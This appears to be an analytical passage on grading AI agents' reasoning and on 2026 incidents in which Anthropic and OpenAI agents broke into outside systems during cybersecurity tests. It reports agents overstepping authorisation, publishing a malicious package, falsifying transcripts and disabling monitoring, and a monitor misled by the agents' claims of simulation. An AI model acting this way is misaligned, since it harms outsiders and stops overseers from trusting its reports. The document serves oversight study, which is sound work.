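| | Grader objects | Grader passes it |
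|---|---|---|
| **Flawed reasoning** (100) | 88 | 12 |
| **Sound reasoning** (900) | 45 | 855 |

About two-thirds of the grader's objections are right, and 1.4% of the deletions it passes are flawed. That would be accurate enough for deciding which runs a person should read, but not for letting an agent delete hospital records on the grader's approval alone.

A perfect score on a small test is weaker evidence than it looks. If the grader catches all n planted flaws, the highest miss rate m that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, satisfies

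(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05

which makes m roughly 3 ÷ n. A grader that catches 100 out of 100 could therefore still miss 3% of flaws. To show a miss rate below 0.1%, the overseer would have to plant about 3,000 flaws, and the grader would have to catch every one.

The overseer can use the same records for the paired-copy tests, in which only the outcome, the common practice, the tone or the client differs. The overseer should make these changes to both sound and flawed records, because the results with citations show that a grader's bias can look like accuracy when the cue appears on only one kind of record.

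To keep the test independent, the team that built the agent shouldn't choose the records or see them beforehand, or it may tune the agent and the grader to them. The grader should preferably come from a different developer, since Lukassen and colleagues cite research showing that models favour their own outputs. But a different developer doesn't guarantee different mistakes. In Lukassen and colleagues' tests, when an irrelevant change altered one 2026 grader's verdict, it also altered a second grader's verdict on the same prompt 30% of the time, compared with only 10% when the first verdict held.

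An overseer who wants a second grader should therefore test it on the 12 flaws that the first one missed. If the second also catches 88% of flaws and its mistakes are independent, it should find ten or eleven of them. If it finds only four, it adds much less protection than the overseer would expect from its score.

*Kumho Tire* is a reason to repeat the test when the grader gets a new kind of task. An update to the model is also a reason to repeat it. The overseer should save the prompt and the model version with every grade, so that someone else can reproduce the grade. A grader that fails the test can still work as a critic, because a person can check its objections. For example, if it objects that the access logs cover only six months, a person can open the logs and see whether that is true.

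## Judging the AI security incidents of 2026 by their reasoning

The database deletion is hypothetical, but in the summer of 2026 investigators had to review the reasoning of agents that had done real damage. Models made by Anthropic and OpenAI had broken into other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September 2026, examines four incidents. Each began as a standard exercise in which a model has to break into a practice machine and find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The instructions also didn't specify which systems were part of the exercise. During runs of roughly 10 to 34 hours, the models got into outsiders' systems.

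Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model kept writing that everything around it was simulated. An internal research model tested whether the internet was real, decided it was a complete replica, and broke into a stranger's system. It stopped when it recognised a real company's name. Claude Opus 4.7 realised that its target was a real company, assumed the company was part of the exercise, and copied and altered its users' records. The fourth incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic has studied it less closely.

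### What the models could have known

The models had some reason to think their surroundings were simulated, because Anthropic had told them so. Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), called this belief "arguably" reasonable and noted that such exercises often include realistic details.

Suppose a model starts with a 1% estimate that it is on the real internet. A detail that any good simulation would copy, such as a company logo, should leave the estimate at about 1%. A sign that is ten times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation should raise it to about 9%, and a second, independent sign of the same strength should raise it to about 50%. A careful agent therefore looks for signs that would be hard to simulate.

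To test how strong the evidence was that the systems were real, Anthropic showed each response that Mythos 5 had received from a computer system to a fresh session of the same model. The fresh sessions judged that 79% of the responses probably came from real systems. In the original run, the model clearly recognised evidence of the real internet in only three actions, or about 1%. Part of this gap is justified, because the fresh sessions had not seen the instruction that there was no internet access. A fairer test would include that instruction and leave out the model's earlier reasoning.

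The trace contains better evidence of a mistake. Mythos 5 noticed early on that the repository seemed real, and wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then persuaded itself that the repository was simulated, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. That was a poor reason, since a model should expect to see dates later than its training data. When outside machines installed the package, Mythos 5 took them for scripted actors in the exercise. Ordinary evidence can't correct a model that treats every sign of reality as proof of a good simulation.

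### What a careful agent would have checked

Mythos 5 never systematically tested whether the internet was real, and Anthropic called its assessment "negligent" as well as biased. The research model did run tests and spent about 50,000 tokens on the question. Some of its evidence pointed to a simulation, such as replies that seemed to arrive too fast. But the model judged that 31% of the evidence pointed to a real internet, while a fresh session judged that 66% did. When Anthropic reran this part of the test, the model concluded 75% of the time that it was in a simulation. A reviewer who graded the model on how much it checked would have rated its reasoning far too highly.

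Opus 4.7 needed to check whether it had permission. When researchers paused copies of its run and asked if it was authorised, it answered yes 75% of the time. They then asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's system, and the model acknowledged every time that the authorisation did not. It could have asked itself the same question with almost no effort.

Stopping would have cost more, because it ends the test. A reviewer can still apply the Hand formula to Mythos 5's own estimate. In one replay, a researcher asked the model how likely it was that its target was real, and it answered 5%. Suppose an attack would cost outsiders $100,000 and abandoning the run would waste $1,000. The expected harm is then $5,000, so the model should have stopped. When the researcher asked why it was continuing, it lowered its estimate to 1–2% or less. At 1%, the expected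 harm only equals the $1,000 cost of stopping, so stopping is no longer clearly worthwhile. A reviewer should distrust an estimate that falls as soon as someone brings up its consequences.

A model that stopped at every realistic detail would ruin many harmless tests. Anthropic's first review found only six of these runs among 141,006. It is more reasonable to expect a model to stop before an action that would harm strangers if its belief were wrong.

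A model also needs a way to stop. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task eight times, but a configuration error kept it from stopping. In reruns, Anthropic told the research model that it could quit without penalty if its environment had failed. When rerun from the point where its practice target went offline, the model quit within four turns every time.

### Careless or reckless?

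Anthropic uses "recklessness" to mean a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. The Massachusetts jury instruction is stricter and requires an act that makes serious injury or death highly likely. The harm Anthropic describes, mostly to data and accounts, would not qualify. Still, Anthropic's reruns come close to testing whether a model missed a risk or disregarded it. If the model had missed the risk, pointing it out should change what the model does.

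| Model | What researchers added to the rerun | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Stronger signs that the internet was real | It acknowledged that the target might be real in 88% of reruns instead of about 11%, but acted just as often (about 45%) |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice that access was not permitted | It acted against the company in 23% of reruns instead of 69%, and then mostly only read data |
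| Research model | A statement in its own reasoning that the company was real | It stopped in every rerun instead of 5.5% |

Mythos 5 came closest to recklessness, because it acknowledged the risk and carried on. When the researchers added a line saying that the system was on the public internet, it never published the package by its original route, although in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to publish it. So it went ahead when there was a substantial chance of reaching real systems but not when this was certain, which is roughly the difference between recklessness and intent.

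Anthropic also calls Opus 4.7 reckless, since it attacked a company it believed to be real. "Negligent" seems more accurate, because the model had hardly considered whether it had permission and mostly held back when the issue was raised. A strict jury might object that the lack of permission was obvious.

The research model did look for evidence, though it misjudged what it found. In July, Anthropic described the model's decision to stop as the behaviour it most wanted to see. But the model stopped in only 5.5% of reruns from that point, so the original decision may have been luck. The reruns lasted at most ten actions, and the model might have stopped later if they had continued.

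In its July account, Anthropic largely accepted what the models wrote about their beliefs, and in September it said that it should not have. One of its AI monitors made a similar mistake. It flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50% when researchers removed it. Because the reasoning referred to a simulation, the monitor had judged that the actions had no real consequences. An overseer should therefore have one grader assess the actions without the reasoning before another grader reads it.

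### The people who set up the tests

In July Anthropic blamed the open connection on a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that supplied the test environments, and said neither company had known the connection was open. Testing every connection beforehand or watching the logs during the runs could have revealed it. Testing was probably much more efficient than relying on the models, since one check of an environment protects every run in it. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic admits Claude isn't perfectly aligned*, Anthropic described the incidents as a "failure of operational security".

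Anthropic believes none of the four incidents would have happened if the environments had been sealed. That makes the misconfiguration a cause, but it doesn't clear the models of blame. Misconfiguration also can't explain a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and it still took unauthorised actions.

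An earlier decision about training is harder to judge. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible, and another without them. It released the second, which employees found much more usable. Anthropic now considers that release a mistake. At the time, its tests showed only a small decline in the second version's alignment, within the normal variation between runs, and there was weak evidence that the exercises made models lazy. The choice may have been reasonable given that evidence, though a court would also consider how much of a burden more testing would have been.

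### METR's investigation of OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two employees of METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them had exchanged messages and files. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on more than 70,000 of these. The investigators also had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' original reasoning.

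These records were extensive but not fully reliable, because agents falsified the record of some of their commands in at least 96 transcripts. The cases METR found were small, obvious experiments, but METR could not rule out subtler ones.

About 700 agents joined the attack. To infer their motives, METR had AI agents label the reasons in the traces of 100 that joined during the busiest period. According to the labels, 97 were trying to get information about the program that would score their task, or access to it, and 21 were trying to help other agents. An agent could have several motives, and METR did not have time to check the labels carefully. Anthropic tested stated reasons with reruns, but METR could not, because OpenAI had restricted access to the research model behind about 95% of the agents.

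The evidence that agents noticed the risk is more direct here than in Anthropic's cases. One wrote that the user had authorised only the target server. Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." That agent disregarded a limit it knew about and appealed to custom as an excuse. The custom was weak evidence, since nearly all the peers were copies of the same model. One agent refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. METR looked for this kind of awareness in only 10 to 30 transcripts, so it can't say how common it was.

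The agents also believed that a scorer would read their transcripts to check that they had solved the task in the intended way, which encouraged them to falsify the transcripts. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI ran no such check, and the agents could have passed by submitting answers they had already worked out illegitimately. OpenAI had contributed to the problem by unintentionally setting impossible tasks. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs can't be broken into in the intended way.

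METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although agents running the same model had taken part in the attack. It found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, and it could not rule out deliberate deception. OpenAI set the scope of the investigation, which excluded its safeguards, how the behaviour arose in training and whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, though METR says the report notes every important redaction. Readers of the version on the forum LessWrong, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, objected that a company with this much control should not call the result independent.

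We can therefore learn a lot from METR's findings about the agents' fault, but very little about whether OpenAI took reasonable care. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* examines why the company's safeguards failed, but METR did not verify that account.

### Starting from the harm

Both investigations began after the damage, so hindsight may have affected them. Anthropic's researchers already knew that the internet was real when they described the evidence that it was real as considerable. They were also judging their own company's models. But their September findings are more credible because they are harsher than the July account, and the researchers published the Mythos 5 transcript for others to check. Anthropic has agreed to an investigation by METR, initially for eight weeks.

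A review that starts from harm also misses careless reasoning that caused none. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as severe, but a model that used the same excuse in a properly sealed test would have hurt nobody. Anthropic did find such cases in training, where Mythos 5 excused reckless or dishonest acts in about 0.025% of episodes on the grounds that the situation was simulated, which was true each time.

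Anthropic then built simulated versions of the exercise. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for the newer Claude Mythos 5.1. These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because the program running the simulation was meant to provoke bad behaviour.

### What OpenAI could have foreseen

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports his claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". The suit alleges public nuisance and deception, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). As of November 17, the case had barely begun.

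METR's timeline may be the strongest support for Bonta's claim. On June 26 an agent gained administrator access to an internal OpenAI system. After an outage on July 4, the company investigated, paused some tests and replaced the system with a fresh copy. It approved new runs on July 7, and the attack on Hugging Face began four days later. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was under way. Once an agent has broken into a company's own system, the company can expect more trouble without predicting its exact form, as in the burning rat case. But OpenAI had taken precautions, and whether they were enough depends on what it knew by July 7.

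Other evidence in the suit has less bearing on foresight. Bonta cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents had disabled monitoring, which can't show what the company knew in July. He also called the attack one of "80 known incidents", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026), but the other incidents would matter only if they happened before the attack. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. That reply would help Bonta's claim if the labs had identified the problem before July.
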